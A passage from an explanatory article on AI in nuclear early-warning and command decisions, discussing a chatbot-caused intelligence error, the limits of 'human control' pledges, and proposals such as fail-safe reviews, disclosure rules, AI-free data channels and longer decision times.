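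Human analysts make mistakes like this too. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the source. A fair comparison would require error rates for analysts with and without AI, which nobody seems to have published.

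Even so, the incident exposes a gap in the pledges. A human wrote the query, sent the report and planned the operation, so if the same thing had happened with a report of an imminent nuclear attack, every government in the table could have claimed that it had kept its pledge.

When operations move faster, people have even less time to check an automated system's output. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI targeting system, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

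### Going beyond the pledge

Several proposals go beyond promising that a human will be present. One is a fail-safe review, in which a country searches its own weapons, warning and command systems for ways that an accident, a false warning or a hacker could cause a launch. Shanahan wants these reviews to use red teams and to include conventional weapons, intelligence tools and ordinary networks that feed into nuclear decisions. He wants them done before a crisis, because during one there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the advice.

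A country can carry out such a review without trusting anyone else, and it benefits even if its rivals do nothing. Reviewers before 1980 might have asked why NORAD's test messages had the same format as real attack warnings. But reviewers can miss a danger, and finding one doesn't fix it. The US Army sent Patriot batteries to Iraq even though it knew from tests that they targeted friendly aircraft. Governments would also have to repeat the reviews as they changed their software. They would probably keep the findings secret, so a rival could not tell how thorough the reviews had been.

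Another option is to limit particular uses of AI. Shanahan sees clear value and little risk in using it for warhead safety and security, where people generally have time to check the results. He thinks some other uses may need outright bans, and he would require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Rules like these are more precise than "human control", so a country's own auditors could check compliance more easily.

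Disclosure might have helped with the Chinese ship, since commanders would have known from the start that a chatbot had identified the cargo. It would help less if staff used AI for nearly every report, because nearly every report would then carry the same label. It would be more useful to label which conclusions came from the AI and which raw intelligence a person had checked.

Independent data channels would let officers check what an automated system reports, as direct sensor data did in November 1979. Today, that would mean keeping at least one route from the sensors to the officers free of AI. A second AI system from another company would be a poor substitute if both used the same data, since one corrupted source could cause errors in both. The drawback is that the military would have to keep training people to read raw data, even though a machine could usually do it faster.

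Giving leaders more time would probably be the most valuable change. A government could stop planning to launch before enemy missiles land, and rely on submarines and better-protected communications to retaliate afterwards. It might lose many of its land-based missiles in a real attack, and it would have to ensure that someone with authority survived to give the order. But its officers could investigate a warning for hours, as officials apparently could with the ship. This would help against human mistakes as well as machine errors, and no one would have to agree on what "human control" means. A government could also make the change alone, and its rivals would benefit, because a leader who has time to wait is less likely to attack them by mistake.
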